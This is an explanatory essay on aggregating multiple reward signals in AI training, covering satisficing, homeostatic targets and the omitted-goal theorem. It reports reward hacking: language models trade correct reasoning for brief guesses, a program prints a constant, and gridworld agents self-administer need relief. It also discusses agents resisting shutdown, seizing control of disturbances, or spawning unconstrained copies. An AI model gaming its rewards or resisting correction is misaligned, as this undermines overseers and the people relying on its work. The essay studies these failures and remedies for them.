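*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) lists monotonicity among four properties a useful reward should have. The variance penalty lacks this property, yet it gave the highest scores with the 7B model. With the 3B model, it finished at 0.023, the lowest of the six methods. A rule that encourages waste in principle can therefore still train a good model, though the variance penalty's results were inconsistent.

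### What standard scores leave out

Standardizing the scores on each channel removes arbitrary differences in units. Multiplying every score on a channel by ten, or adding five to each, leaves the standard scores unchanged. But standardizing also removes differences that developers intended. The medical criteria had priorities, such as 1.0 for an essential criterion and 0.3 for an optional one. Montero and colleagues multiplied the scores by these priorities before standardizing, so standardizing cancelled the priorities for criteria that a response either meets or fails.

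They also applied the priorities after standardizing, with one run per method at 7B. GDPO's final score rose from 0.026 to 0.213, slightly above the 0.204 that RVPO reached without them. RVPO's score fell to 0.078. One run each is weak evidence, but sensible weights might prevent much of the decline without a concave rule.

Standardizing also changes what counts as a neglected goal. If only one of 16 responses meets a criterion, that response gets a standard score of 3.9 and the others get −0.3. If only one response fails, it gets −3.9. The soft minimum therefore penalizes a response heavily for failing a criterion that the others meet, but hardly at all for failing one that almost all of them fail. If all 16 fail, the channel doesn't distinguish between them.

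Measurements at 3B fit this. The criterion on which the model was consistently weakest got 1.01 times an equal share of the weight under RVPO and 0.92 times under the strict minimum. Neither rule gave that criterion noticeably more weight, so it is unclear how much of RVPO's success comes from preventing its neglect.

Putting goals on an equal scale can make the combined score less accurate. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied judges whose scores separate good from bad responses more sharply on some criteria than on others. They used the correct answers to rescale the scores on each criterion, so that responses that met it averaged 1 and those that failed it averaged 0. With one judge, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, because rescaling magnified the errors on criteria where the judge's scores barely separated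 good responses from bad.

Fan and colleagues did better by capping extreme scores at both ends, which raised the share to 77.2%. Their rule is not concave, because all scores below the lower limit count the same. It limits the effect of a judge's wild errors but doesn't account for how severe a failure is, whereas a soft minimum gives severe failures the most weight.

### A grader that tosses a coin

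A soft minimum treats a low score the same way whether it comes from a bad response or a bad grader. To measure the effect, Montero and colleagues corrupted the weakest criterion in the 3B medical runs. The table shows how much weight that criterion received, as a multiple of an equal share. Under averaging, this multiple is always 1.

| Corruption | RVPO | Strict minimum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01 | 0.92 |
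| A quarter of verdicts reversed at random | 1.12 | 1.70 |
| Half of verdicts reversed at random | 1.19 | 2.10 |
| A quarter of passes changed to fails | 1.06 | 1.17 |

Reversing half the grader's verdicts at random leaves the criterion with no information, but the strict minimum then gives it more than twice its fair share of weight. This is probably because almost all responses had been failing the criterion, which gave each failure a standard score near zero. Once half of them pass at random, each failure scores about −1 and is more often the lowest score in its response. RVPO spreads its weight over several channels, so it amplifies the noise much less, though still more than averaging does.

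The corruption had no detectable effect on HealthBench, where scores changed by less than 0.01. But only one of at least five criteria was faulty, and its errors did not depend on what the responses said. The experiment did not test errors that a model can learn to exploit, such as those of a grader that rewards long answers. The soft minimum should limit how much a model gains from pushing one faulty score far above the rest. But if a faulty grader keeps failing good answers that lack some stock phrase, the soft minimum would create a stronger incentive to use the phrase than averaging would.

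## Training runs in which the easy reward crowded out the hard one

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small language model on different rewards and gave them the same mathematics problems. One problem was to find the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21. The copy trained only for correctness wrote 205 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning and correctly answered 4, while the copy trained for both correctness and brevity wrote 8 tokens and answered 1. The failure came from how training combined the two rewards, neither of which was faulty. Li and colleagues prove that a wide class of rules for combining rewards fails in the same way.

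### Why the easy reward wins

The proof uses a simplified setting with two rewards, each either 0 or 1. The language model chooses among three strategies, which we can call guessing, reasoning and doing nothing useful.

| Strategy | Chance of both rewards | Brevity only | Correctness only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | η | 1 − η | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning | η | 0 | (1 − η)ρ | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |
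| Nothing useful | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Guessing always earns the brevity reward, while reasoning sometimes earns nothing. When reasoning doesn't earn both rewards, it gets the right answer with probability ρ.

An aggregation rule *f* is symmetric if swapping the rewards makes no difference, so *f*(1, 0) = *f*(0, 1). The theorem covers every symmetric rule that gives credit for a single success:

*f*(0, 0) < *f*(0, 1) ≤ *f*(1, 1)

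If η and ρ are both below 1, training under such a rule drives the probability of guessing towards 1, whatever mix of strategies the model starts with. (The proof follows the average update made by GRPO, the algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt.)

The first step compares the average rewards of the two strategies. They score the same when they earn both rewards. Otherwise guessing always scores *f*(0, 1), while reasoning scores the same amount only with probability ρ. Guessing is therefore ahead by

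(1 − η)(1 − ρ) × [*f*(1, 0) − *f*(0, 0)]

With η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and a plain sum, guessing averages 1.10 and reasoning 1.01.

GRPO then converts rewards into standard scores within each group of responses. A response's standard score never falls when its own reward rises, so guessing also has a higher average standard score than reasoning. Doing nothing useful has the lowest average, and it disappears. The standard scores in a group average zero, so once only guessing and reasoning remain, guessing has a positive average and reasoning a negative one, and each further update makes guessing more likely.

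Reasoning can become more common at first, because training has more effect on strategies the model already uses often. In one calculation, the model began by reasoning 45% of the time and guessing 5%. Reasoning increased for a while, but guessing eventually reached 99%, after about 10,000 updates. With other starting points and success rates, this took a million updates. The theorem describes where training ends up, and a short run might stop before then.

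Whether guessing is a failure depends on what the developer values. If correctness is worth 0.9 and brevity 0.1, guessing in this example scores 0.19 on average and reasoning scores 0.83. If correctness and brevity are worth the same, guessing is better. A symmetric rule, though, treats a short wrong answer as equal to a long right one whatever the developer values.

### A curve through two points

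Diminishing returns might seem to help, since the model soon has plenty of brevity. But suppose a rule applies a concave curve *g* to each reward and adds the results. If a reward *r* is always 0 or 1, the curve takes only two values, and

*g*(*r*) = *g*(0) + [*g*(1) − *g*(0)] × *r*

A response is either short or not, so there is no second unit of brevity to discount, and the concave function is effectively a straight line. The concave sum is the plain sum multiplied by one constant and shifted by another. GRPO cancels both constants when it converts rewards to standard scores, so training is identical with either sum.

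Li and colleagues checked this with the sum of logarithms of probabilities described in the previous section. The smaller of their two main models got 12.5% of answers right under that rule and 11.9% under the plain sum, while the larger got 20.0% and 20.7%, respectively. Both differences are within the noise.

Atkinson's equivalent level is also a nonlinear function of the total reward. At ε = 0.5, it gives 0 for no successes, 0.25 for one and 1 for two, whereas a plain average gives 0, 0.5 and 1. This favours responses that earn both rewards, but the theorem still applies because 0.25 is more than 0. At ε = 1 and above, a response that misses either reward scores 0, so the equivalent level equals the minimum.

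This argument does not apply to RVPO, the soft minimum in the previous section, because RVPO applies a nonlinear function to standard scores, which can take many values. Li and colleagues did not test RVPO, but they did test a method that adds standard scores directly, and it failed much as the plain sum did.

### Correct and brief

In the main experiment, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on hard mathematics problems for 500 steps. Responses under 200 tokens earned the brevity reward. The table gives results on 1,498 new problems. Pass@4 is the share of problems that a model solved at least once in four attempts.

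| Training reward | 1.7B: pass@4 | Average tokens | Right and short | 4B: pass@4 | Average tokens | Right and short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.140 | 479 | 0.006 | 0.076 | 497 | 0.003 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 328 | 0.043 | 0.634 | 310 | 0.118 |
| Plain sum | 0.138 | 9 | 0.119 | 0.220 | 9 | 0.207 |
| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 0.202 | 40 | 0.154 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.200 |
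| Minimum | 0.142 | 9 | 0.125 | 0.219 | 9 | 0.205 |
| Brevity counts only if right | 0.453 | 220 | 0.164 | 0.581 | 175 | 0.332 |

When trained on the plain sum of the rewards, both models ended up writing a guessed number in a fixed template. The smaller model solved no more problems than it had before training.

Reducing the weight on brevity to 10% barely helped. As in RVPO's medical test, standardizing cancels the weight, and it does so on exactly the problems the model can't yet solve. If a model writes eight responses to a problem, all of them wrong and one of them short, the short one gets the same standard score whether brevity has a weight of 0.5 or 0.001.

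Li and colleagues also tried rewarding negative final answers, although only about 5% of the problems have one. Under the plain sum, nearly every answer became negative, and pass@4 fell to 0.026 and 0.041 for the two models. Giving this reward a weight of 10% prevented this drop in the larger model, which scored 0.616, but not in the smaller, which scored 0.040. In a programming test with a reward for speed, the smaller model's pass@4 was 0.325 when trained on correctness alone and 0.096 when trained on the plain sum. One program printed a constant without reading its input.

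The damage is sometimes milder. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the plain sum, with a limit of 4,000 tokens. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, accuracy fell from 55.4% to 50.2%, while the share of responses over the limit fell from 85.6% to 2.1%. Accuracy rose slightly on an easier set. The looser limit probably left enough room to reason, so the model could earn the length reward without guessing.

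### Why the minimum failed too

The minimum is the most inequality-averse rule in Atkinson's family and gives no credit for brevity alone, so the theorem doesn't cover it. In the simplified model, guessing and reasoning are equally likely to earn both rewards, so the minimum favors neither. The strategy that starts out more common tends to displace the other.

In the experiment, the minimum favoured guessing. Before training, responses averaged nearly 500 tokens, and fewer than 1% were both right and short. A long correct solution earned nothing, while a bare guess was always short and, by the end of training, was right about 12% of the time on the smaller model and 20% on the larger. To do better than guessing, a model had to learn to reason in under 200 tokens, but it got no credit for correct reasoning until the response was that short.

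Training on the minimum produced a larger share of responses that were both right and short than training on correctness alone. The rule in the last row of the table produced a still larger share, at 0.164 and 0.332, so the models trained on the minimum had not found the best behaviour even by the minimum's own standard. The balanced agent in the ten-hours example could compare every possible split and choose the best, but a language model learns from the responses it happens to write. Training can therefore lead to a poor result even when the rule ranks the final results sensibly.

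The failure also depends on the model. Two Llama models trained on the minimum with a 128-token limit learned to reason within the limit and got 55–62% of answers right, compared with 77% when trained on correctness alone. Before training, they got about half the answers right on a problem set chosen to suit them, so they probably wrote enough short correct solutions for training to reinforce.

### Credit for brevity only when the answer is right

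Li and colleagues' remedy, trust-anchored gating, makes the brevity reward depend on correctness. With *P* for correctness, *B* for brevity and a positive number λ, the score is

*P* × (1 + λ*B*) / (1 + λ)

At λ = 1, which they used in the main experiment, a wrong answer scores 0, a long right answer ½ and a short right answer 1. These scores are the average of the correctness reward and the minimum. The half credit for long right answers provides the intermediate step that the minimum lacks. In the simplified model, they prove that training then leads to reasoning for any positive λ, as long as reasoning sometimes succeeds.

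Pass@4 reached 0.453 and 0.581, slightly below the scores from training on correctness alone, and responses were 33% and 44% shorter. The drop was larger on the Llama models, where 66% and 63% of answers were right, compared with 77% for correctness alone. The gate also didn't eliminate guessing, since 39% of the smaller Qwen model's responses were short and wrong.

Liu and colleagues had already used this gate. They found that cutting the weight on length to a half had little effect, so they gave credit for staying within the length limit only when the answer was right. With GDPO, this raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of responses over the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%.

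This remedy does not rely on diminishing returns. It rewards brevity only when the answer is correct, however brief the model's answers already are. The rule works because it ranks correctness above brevity, which requires someone to decide which goal comes first.

Li and colleagues propose a test to make that decision. They train a copy of the model briefly on each reward alone, then measure how far its writing has moved from the original's. The reward that changes the model least becomes the anchor, because they expect shortcuts to usually be things the original model almost never wrote. Correctness became the anchor in every setting they tried. But a reward that the model already earns on every response, such as one for writing in English, would not change the model at all, so it would become the anchor however trivial it was. Li and colleagues acknowledge that small changes do not guarantee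 that a reward reflects what people want, and that their method assumes a single main goal.

### Shifting weight to the goals that lag

Another approach changes the reward weights during training, so nobody has to name the main goal in advance. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with rewards for accuracy, format and length. With fixed equal weights, the average total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 out of 3 between steps 35 and 40, while accuracy fell from 26% to 9%. A wrong answer still scored 2 if it had the right format and stayed within the length limit.

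Their method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), gives more weight to goals that are behind the others, vary a lot or have stopped improving. It multiplies a factor for each of these signals, then rescales the weights so that they average 1. The factor for being behind is

ln(1 + e^(5*d*))

where *d* is how far a goal's average score is below the mean across goals. Suppose accuracy averages 0.3, and format and length 0.9 each. Using this factor alone, accuracy gets a weight of 2.3 and the other two get 0.34 each. A wrong answer with perfect format and length now scores 0.68, well below the 2.3 for a right answer that fails on both.

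This resembles diminishing returns, but the discount depends on the model's average score instead of the score of a single response. Under the priority view, scoring averages differs from scoring outcomes in the same way. An average can take any value between 0 and 1, so applying a curve to it can make a difference.

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version. It multiplies each goal's weight by (1 − *s*)^γ, where *s* is the goal's average score as a share of the maximum. The weights stay fixed at γ = 0, while at γ = 1 a goal that has reached 0.9 keeps a tenth of its weight. In a 7-billion-parameter model, raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the average correctness score from 0.448 to 0.540 and lowered the length score from 0.997 to 0.899. Each figure is an average of three runs, which makes this some of the clearest evidence that diminishing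 returns can help when applied to average scores.

Adaptive weights could share a weakness of soft minimums, since a grader that wrongly gives low scores makes a goal look neglected. Wang and colleagues tested this by setting the length score to zero for about 30% of responses, chosen regardless of quality. Correctness fell by 5.9 percentage points with fixed weights, by 2.1 to 2.7 points with their own adaptive method, and by 10.2 points with DVAO, an adaptive method that adjusts the weights according to how much each reward varies. These were single runs, and a model could not have learned to exploit the errors.

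A goal can also have a low average because it is hard or impossible to improve, in which case extra weight achieves little. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) instead gives more weight to rewards that less often differ between responses to the same prompt.

### A verdict that depends on ε

In Yuan and colleagues' results, which run did better can depend on the choice of ε. The table gives the Qwen3-4B-Instruct scores, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems, and the equivalent level at four values of ε. An earlier method, DRBO-delta, gives more weight to goals that have recently improved.

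| Run | Accuracy | Format | Length | ε = 0 (plain mean) | ε = 1 (geometric mean) | ε = 2 (harmonic mean) | ε = ∞ (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 | 43.2 | 40.2 | 25.6 |
| Fixed weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 | 69.3 | 62.7 | 37.5 |
| DRBO-delta | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 | 77.6 | 74.1 | 51.2 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 | 66.6 | 66.5 | 60.7 |

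Fixed weights score higher than AMRP on the plain and geometric means, but lower on the harmonic mean and the minimum. The ranking reverses at an ε of about 1.4, so two people applying the same formula correctly could disagree. One using a lower ε would say that AMRP underperformed by giving up about 25 points each on format and length to gain 23 on accuracy, while one using a higher ε would say that fixed weights over-optimized format and length.

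DRBO-delta scored higher than fixed weights on all three goals, so fixed weights simply underperformed, whatever the value of ε. DRBO-delta also beats AMRP until ε reaches about 4.5, so calling AMRP the most balanced run requires a very strong aversion to inequality.

These are single runs, and the averages combine problem sets with different results. On the easiest set, AMRP beats fixed weights even on the plain mean, 90.8 to 88.4. The trade-off comes from the harder sets, where more responses reached the 3,000-token limit before finishing and so lost points for format and length. One of those sets has only 30 distinct problems but counts for a third of the average.

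Another, simpler reason to prefer AMRP to fixed weights is that accuracy matters more than length. A weighted sum favours AMRP once accuracy has more than about 51% of the weight, even without diminishing returns. Swapping the accuracy and length scores in both runs separates this reason from a preference for balance. Fixed weights would then have an accuracy of 94.2 and a length score of 37.5, and AMRP would have 69.3 and 60.7. The harmonic mean would still favour AMRP by the same margin, but most people who wanted their mathematics problems solved would now choose fixed weights.

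## Goals with a point of "enough"

When the score is a sum of logarithms, further progress on any goal always raises it, if only slightly. People who warn against over-optimizing often mean instead that at some point one has enough and should stop. Beyond that point, more may be harmless but not worth pursuing, like a slightly better price for a house, or it may do damage, like more heat in a room that is already warm.

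### Simon's house seller

The American social scientist Herbert Simon called the policy of settling for good enough "satisficing". In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon traced his interest in the subject to a field study in Milwaukee in 1934–35. The school board and the public works department ran the city's playgrounds together. Their heads seemed to agree on the aims but kept disagreeing about how much to spend on maintenance and how much on supervising play. According to Simon's economics books, they should have balanced the return on another dollar spent on each. They couldn't, because nobody could measure those returns. A concave rule requires the same knowledge, since the agent in the ten-hours example finds the five-and-five split by comparing what another hour brings to each goal.

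Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, suggested that people replace the full scale of values with two, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might regard any price of $15,000 or more as satisfactory. Simon gave two reasons why the seller might treat $16,000 and $25,000 alike, even though this seems irrational. Offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller never gets to choose between those two. And if the benefit of extra money falls steeply, two values may approximate it well enough.

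Stopping at "enough" can save a great deal of effort. Simon estimated that eight moves by each player from the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ variations. By looking for a clearly won position instead of the best one, he needed to examine fewer than 100.

The best defence of satisficing is that searching has costs. Suppose every offer for the house is equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and waiting for each one costs the seller $200.

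| Lowest price the seller accepts | Average number of offers | Average price | Average price minus waiting costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 | $15,000 | $14,800 |
| $15,000 | 2 | $17,500 | $17,100 |
| $18,000 | 5 | $19,000 | $18,000 |
| $19,500 | 20 | $19,750 | $15,750 |

The best policy is to take the first offer of at least $18,000. A seller who holds out for $19,500 gets a higher price but ends up with less money, because the longer wait costs more than the higher price adds. Stopping at $18,000 is therefore not simply underperformance.

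Simon showed in 1956 that selling a house can be treated as a maximizing problem of this kind. But to calculate the $18,000, the seller must know the range of offers and the cost of waiting, and Simon thought real decisions were usually too complex for that. He expected people to raise their standard for a satisfactory offer when good offers are common and lower it when they are rare. He suggested that this might even match the best policy in the long run. A seller who guesses $15,000 keeps 95% of what the best policy would bring.

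An agent with several goals could set a satisfactory level for each and accept any option that reaches them all. This prevents the agent from neglecting any goal. It also doesn't depend on units, since "at least 9 units of money and 6 of wellbeing" allows the same options when converted to other units. But it gives no guidance if no option reaches every level, and no reason to prefer the better options if many do.

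### Good enough for morality

That last gap caused trouble when philosophers applied satisficing to ethics. Consequentialists judge acts by their results, and most hold that people must always do whatever brings the best results. By that standard, it is wrong to go to the cinema or buy a spare pair of shoes whenever the money could do more good elsewhere. In 1984 the philosopher Michael Slote proposed instead that an act is right if its results are good enough.

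Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, formulated several versions of this view and found that each permits people to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. Slater's *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* retells an example from the philosopher Tim Mulgan in which the view can permit killing. A trolley with ten people on board is heading for a cliff. You can stop it by pushing a heavy sandbag onto the tracks, or by shooting a bystander named Bob so that his body falls in the way. Shooting Bob saves ten people and kills one, which is roughly 90% of the good that the sandbag would do. If 90% is good enough, the view permits the shooting.

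The ten-hours example has a milder version of the same fault. If 9 units of money and 6 of wellbeing are good enough, the rule permits the agent to stop after six hours, which is underperformance. It would also permit an agent that already had 15 and 10 to throw away the difference. The rule scores the two results the same, so it allows this waste but doesn't require it. The agent could avoid the fault by breaking ties in favour of having more, but it would then be maximizing again among satisfactory options.

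According to Slater's *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*, philosophers have widely rejected satisficing consequentialism for more than twenty years. But its critics and defenders may have been discussing different kinds of satisficing. In *How to think about satisficing*, Tucker (2016) separates people who want as much good as possible but settle for less because something else matters too, such as their family or somebody's rights, from people who aim only at enough and take the worse option because it is enough. Tucker finds that nearly all defences of satisficing support the first kind, while critics object to the second. Slote's own examples include turning down a snack one would enjoy and accepting less than the top price for a home, and a person could do either for the sake of another goal. Only someone who aims at enough and has no competing reason is underperforming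 in the sense used here. Tucker thinks the three main objections to this second kind of satisficing fail, but he knows of no good argument for it.

Suppose a genie offers you any level of wellbeing you name, with no upper limit. Whatever level you name, you could have named a higher one, so every choice counts as underperformance. Diminishing returns don't solve this problem, because even if value grows only logarithmically, each extra unit adds something. Many philosophers think it is rational to name some very high level and stop there.

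### Limits on what morality can ask

The other main defence is that the best act may be too much to ask of someone. In *Willpower Satisficing*, Chappell limits how much willpower morality can require. On this view, people must do as much good as they can within that limit. If they choose to exert themselves beyond it, they must do as much good as that greater effort allows.

Chappell measures the burden by effort rather than cost. Someone who set up a donation of a large part of their savings while sleepwalking now only has to leave it alone. They would lose as much money as someone who had never thought of making the same donation, but they would find it much easier to comply. Chappell concludes that asking them to give is less demanding.

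This version never permits waste. If you can save two children from a collapsing building only by letting your arms be crushed, you may refuse, but if you accept the injury, you must save both. In the terms used here, reducing effort is another goal, and Chappell's rule allows a worse result only if it takes less effort. The agent that left four hours empty would have to show that using them was too hard.

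Slater replies by changing the case so that the sandbag is slightly harder to push than the trigger is to pull. If morality requires no effort of you in this situation, you may do nothing, but you may also shoot Bob, because nothing better is possible with that amount of effort. Chappell says the limit on required effort should rise when a little more effort would do much more good. Slater argues that changes of this sort either fail to rule out similar cases or make morality very demanding again. In *Rethinking Demandingness*, Case denies that satisficing reduces morality's demands at all. Chappell's version does answer Bradley's objection about gratuitous waste, but an older problem remains, because a theory of "enough" still needs a basis for deciding how much good a person may give up to spare themselves some effort.

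### When too much does harm

Satisficing treats anything beyond enough as optional. Many biological needs work differently, since a person can drink too much water as well as too little. Organisms keep such quantities near a right amount, which biologists call homeostasis. Roland Pihlakas, whose experiments with language models appeared earlier, wants developers to give AI systems goals of the same kind. His formula for a set of these bounded targets is

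reward = −Σ *w*ᵢ × (targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²

where *w*ᵢ is the weight on each goal. The best possible score is zero, with every level on target. Because the formula squares the distances, it penalizes one large miss more than several small ones. With equal weights, one level that is 10 units off costs 100 points, while two that are 5 units off cost 50 together.

The table compares this with other ways of scoring a single goal when 10 units is enough.

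| Amount | Satisfactory or not | Capped at 10 | ln(1 + amount) | Minus the squared distance from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 1.8 | −25 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 10 | 2.8 | −25 |
| 20 | 1 | 10 | 3.0 | −100 |

In the last three columns, no unit adds more than the one before it. For the squared distance, the score changes at a rate of 2 × (10 − amount), which falls steadily as the amount grows, so the score is concave. The rate is zero at 10 and negative beyond that, so the score is not monotone, and an agent with 15 units should discard 5. Under a cap, like the one on chocolates in the overearning experiments, the agent has no reason to collect more than 10 units or to discard any.

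Whether discarding the surplus is a mistake depends on the goal. It is right for room temperature, because people want a comfortable room, and a room at 20 degrees is no worse than one at 30. If we score the room by how close it is to 20 degrees, closer is always better, so the rule is monotone. Knowledge can't be rescored this way. A doctor who has reached a target for how much to know about a disease would lose points by reading about a better treatment, and could regain them by forgetting it.

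Pihlakas accepts that some goals have no upper target. He gives bounded targets to most biological and emotional needs and uses diminishing returns for resources such as money. He explains that people can store resources in advance but have to keep meeting needs such as food and water.

When the two kinds of score are added together, a change of units can change the trade-off between them. Suppose money is scored by its natural logarithm and temperature by the squared distance from its target in degrees Celsius. Being 3 degrees off loses 9 points, and money would have to increase about 8,100-fold to make up for it. In Fahrenheit the same error is 5.4 degrees and loses 29 points, which would take an increase of more than four trillion-fold. Dividing the weight on temperature by 3.24 restores the original choices. The scales' different zero points don't matter here, though they would with logarithms,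 because 20°C and 68°F are the same target and only distances from it count.

### What bounded targets might prevent

Pihlakas expects that an agent asked to make 100 paperclips would make them and then stop, whereas a maximizer would go on to use up everything it could reach. Because the agent has less to gain from extreme actions, it should share resources more readily and resist less when people try to correct it or switch it off. It should also adapt more easily when people change its targets.

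The claim about resting is open to doubt, because an agent can rarely be certain that it has met its target. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance that someone will steal all 100 paperclips. The expected penalty is 100² / 10,000, or 1 point. If the agent builds a fortress that cuts the chance to one in a million, the expected penalty falls to 0.01. More generally,

expected penalty = (target − average level)² + variance

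so an agent whose average is exactly on target can still do better by making the level steadier. It could do that by taking control of whatever disturbs the level. If being switched off would let the level drift, it also has some reason to resist.

A reader of Pihlakas's proposal raised a similar worry. A lazy agent, which dislikes effort, wouldn't build the fortress itself, but it could easily make a copy of itself without the laziness and let the copy build it. Pihlakas replied that making the copy has a drawback, since the original agent would be accountable for whatever the copy did. He added that walls have diminishing returns, so a well-designed agent should at some point turn to its other goals. That second argument works only if pursuing those goals takes time or materials away from the fortress, and a very capable agent might be able to do everything at once. Pihlakas describes bounded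 targets as necessary for safety but not sufficient.

He also concedes that people may set the targets badly. Suppose two needs share a supply of 10 units and the right amount for each is 5. If someone sets the first target at 8 instead, the agent gives 6.5 units to the first need and 3.5 to the second. If someone sets it at 15, the agent gives all 10 units to the first need. A weighted sum produces the same corner solution, but here the rule is concave and the weights are equal. A sum of logarithms would have divided the supply evenly without any targets.

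Other people could also exploit such an agent by pushing one of its levels far out of range, which could force it to drop everything else and respond. Developers who build maximizers might also end up with more powerful systems than those who build agents that stop at enough. Because the penalty for missing a target can grow without limit, an agent with many targets may become unable to act, like the agents in the previous experiments that refused every plan with a large loss.

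### Agents that satisfied themselves

Bounding a reward limits how much an agent can gain by cheating. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether this makes bounded rewards safe from cheating, using agents that had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square in a small simulated grid. The agents received one reward for finishing, which was close to 1 for a quick solution, and another for relieving three needs.

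The needs were to see new views, to pick something up and to open a door. Each could range from 0 to 1. They started at 0.5 and grew a little with every step until the agent did the relevant thing. Their combined pressure was the sum of their squares,

*D* = *h*₁² + *h*₂² + *h*₃²

which is Pihlakas's penalty with every target at zero. At each step the reward was the amount by which *D* had fallen, or a negative number if it had risen.

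In some runs, Metoyer also gave the agents an action that set all three needs to zero at once. Agents with this action learned to solve the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without it. In a second task, where the agents had to unlock a door and pick up a ball, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it.

The reward does not favour this outcome. Over a whole episode of *T* steps, the rewards for relief add up to

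(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + (*D*₁ − *D*₂) + … + (*D*ₜ₋₁ − *D*ₜ) = *D*₀ − *D*ₜ

with *t* standing for the last step. All the terms in between cancel. Since *D* starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 and can't go below zero, no agent can collect more than 0.75, however often it resets its needs. The cap also holds when later rewards count for less, as they did in training. An agent that doesn't finish the task gets nothing else.

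An agent that does finish can get much more. Metoyer found the shortest solution for each of 200 layouts of the first task and worked out what an agent would earn by following it and resetting its needs once or twice on the way. The total was at least 1.46 on every layout. The trained agents averaged about 0.7 on the same layouts, nearly all of the 0.75 available without finishing. The best policy therefore uses the reset and still solves the task, so the collapse was a failure of learning and not of the objective. (The calculation assumes an agent that can see the whole grid, whereas the real ones saw only a small area around them. But the same agents usually solved the task when they had no reset.)

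These agents mostly behaved almost at random rather than pressing the reset obsessively. An agent choosing uniformly among its seven actions would reset its needs on 14% of steps. The trained agents did so on only 6% to 10% of steps when needs grew slowly, and on 19% to 27% when needs grew faster. They picked up the key in most episodes but rarely opened the door.

Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. An agent acting at random for 640 steps, the most an episode allowed, would press the reset about 91 times. That would keep its needs low and earn it most of the 0.75 before it had learned anything. The agent is then rewarded constantly for relief, while the reward for finishing is rare and may be hard to detect among the fluctuations. The agents typically reached the goal within the first 30,000 of 2 million training steps, but few learned to return to it. Like the language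 models that learned to guess, they learned to get an easy reward instead of a hard one, though here the hard one was worth more.

A small penalty for using the reset solved the problem. These results are for the first task with slowly growing needs, using one setting of the learning algorithm.

| Reward | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|
| Finishing the task only | 11 of 20 |
| Finishing and relief, no reset | 20 of 20 |
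| Finishing and relief, free reset | 1 of 20 |
| The same, with a charge of 0.01 per reset | 3 of 20 |
| The same, with a charge of 0.1 per reset | 20 of 20 |
| The same, with a charge of 1 per reset | 20 of 20 |

Rewarding relief helped the agents when they had to earn it, but was worse than not rewarding it when they could give it to themselves. Metoyer had predicted that only about 3 of 20 runs would succeed with a charge of 0.1 for using the reset. In a simplified version of the task, the best policy stops using the reset once the charge exceeds about 0.011, so 0.1 was well above what a perfect learner would have needed. All the experiments used the same learning algorithm, and a different one might not collapse in this way.

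Penalizing the reset works only if the designer knows which action is the shortcut. Some agents found another shortcut without any reset. In the first task, when needs grew quickly, they repeatedly picked up and dropped the key, since each pick-up relieved a need. At the fastest growth rate, this kept one need low while the other two rose almost to their maximum, even though the squared formula penalizes such neglect. These agents lost between 1.3 and 1.5 points an episode on relief.

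## Goals missing from the list, or counted twice

Every aggregation rule so far balances only the listed goals, but when people complain about over-optimizing, the harm often falls on something nobody listed. Suppose an agent divides 12 units of effort among three equally important goals, and the value of each goal is the logarithm of the effort it gets. The best split is 4, 4 and 4. If the list leaves out the third goal, the agent maximizes ln *x* + ln *y* and spends 6, 6 and 0. The missing goal gets the worst possible result, just as it would under a plain sum.

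To see how much value this loses, suppose the value of each goal is ln(1 + *x*), so that getting nothing is bad but not infinitely bad.

| Split of 12 units | Total value of all three goals |
|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.83 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 3.89 |
| 12, 0, 0 | 2.56 |

The concave rule does better than putting everything into one goal, but only because it balances the two goals on its list.

### The omitted-goal theorem

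*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this result. In its model, a state of the world consists of *L* numbers, one for each attribute people care about. People's utility *U* rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state *s* is possible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where the cost function *C* also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. People can describe only some of the attributes to a robot, so they give it a proxy utility that rises with each of those and doesn't depend on the rest. The robot then gradually changes the world to make the proxy as high as possible.

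If the robot settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the robot could lower one slightly without affecting the proxy, then raise the proxy by spending the freed resources on a listed attribute, so the state would not be final.

This proof requires only that the proxy is continuous and rises with each listed attribute. Sums of logarithms and sums of square roots both meet these conditions, so using either one does not protect a goal missing from the list. The theorem does not apply to a capped goal, because the proxy stops rising once the agent reaches the cap.

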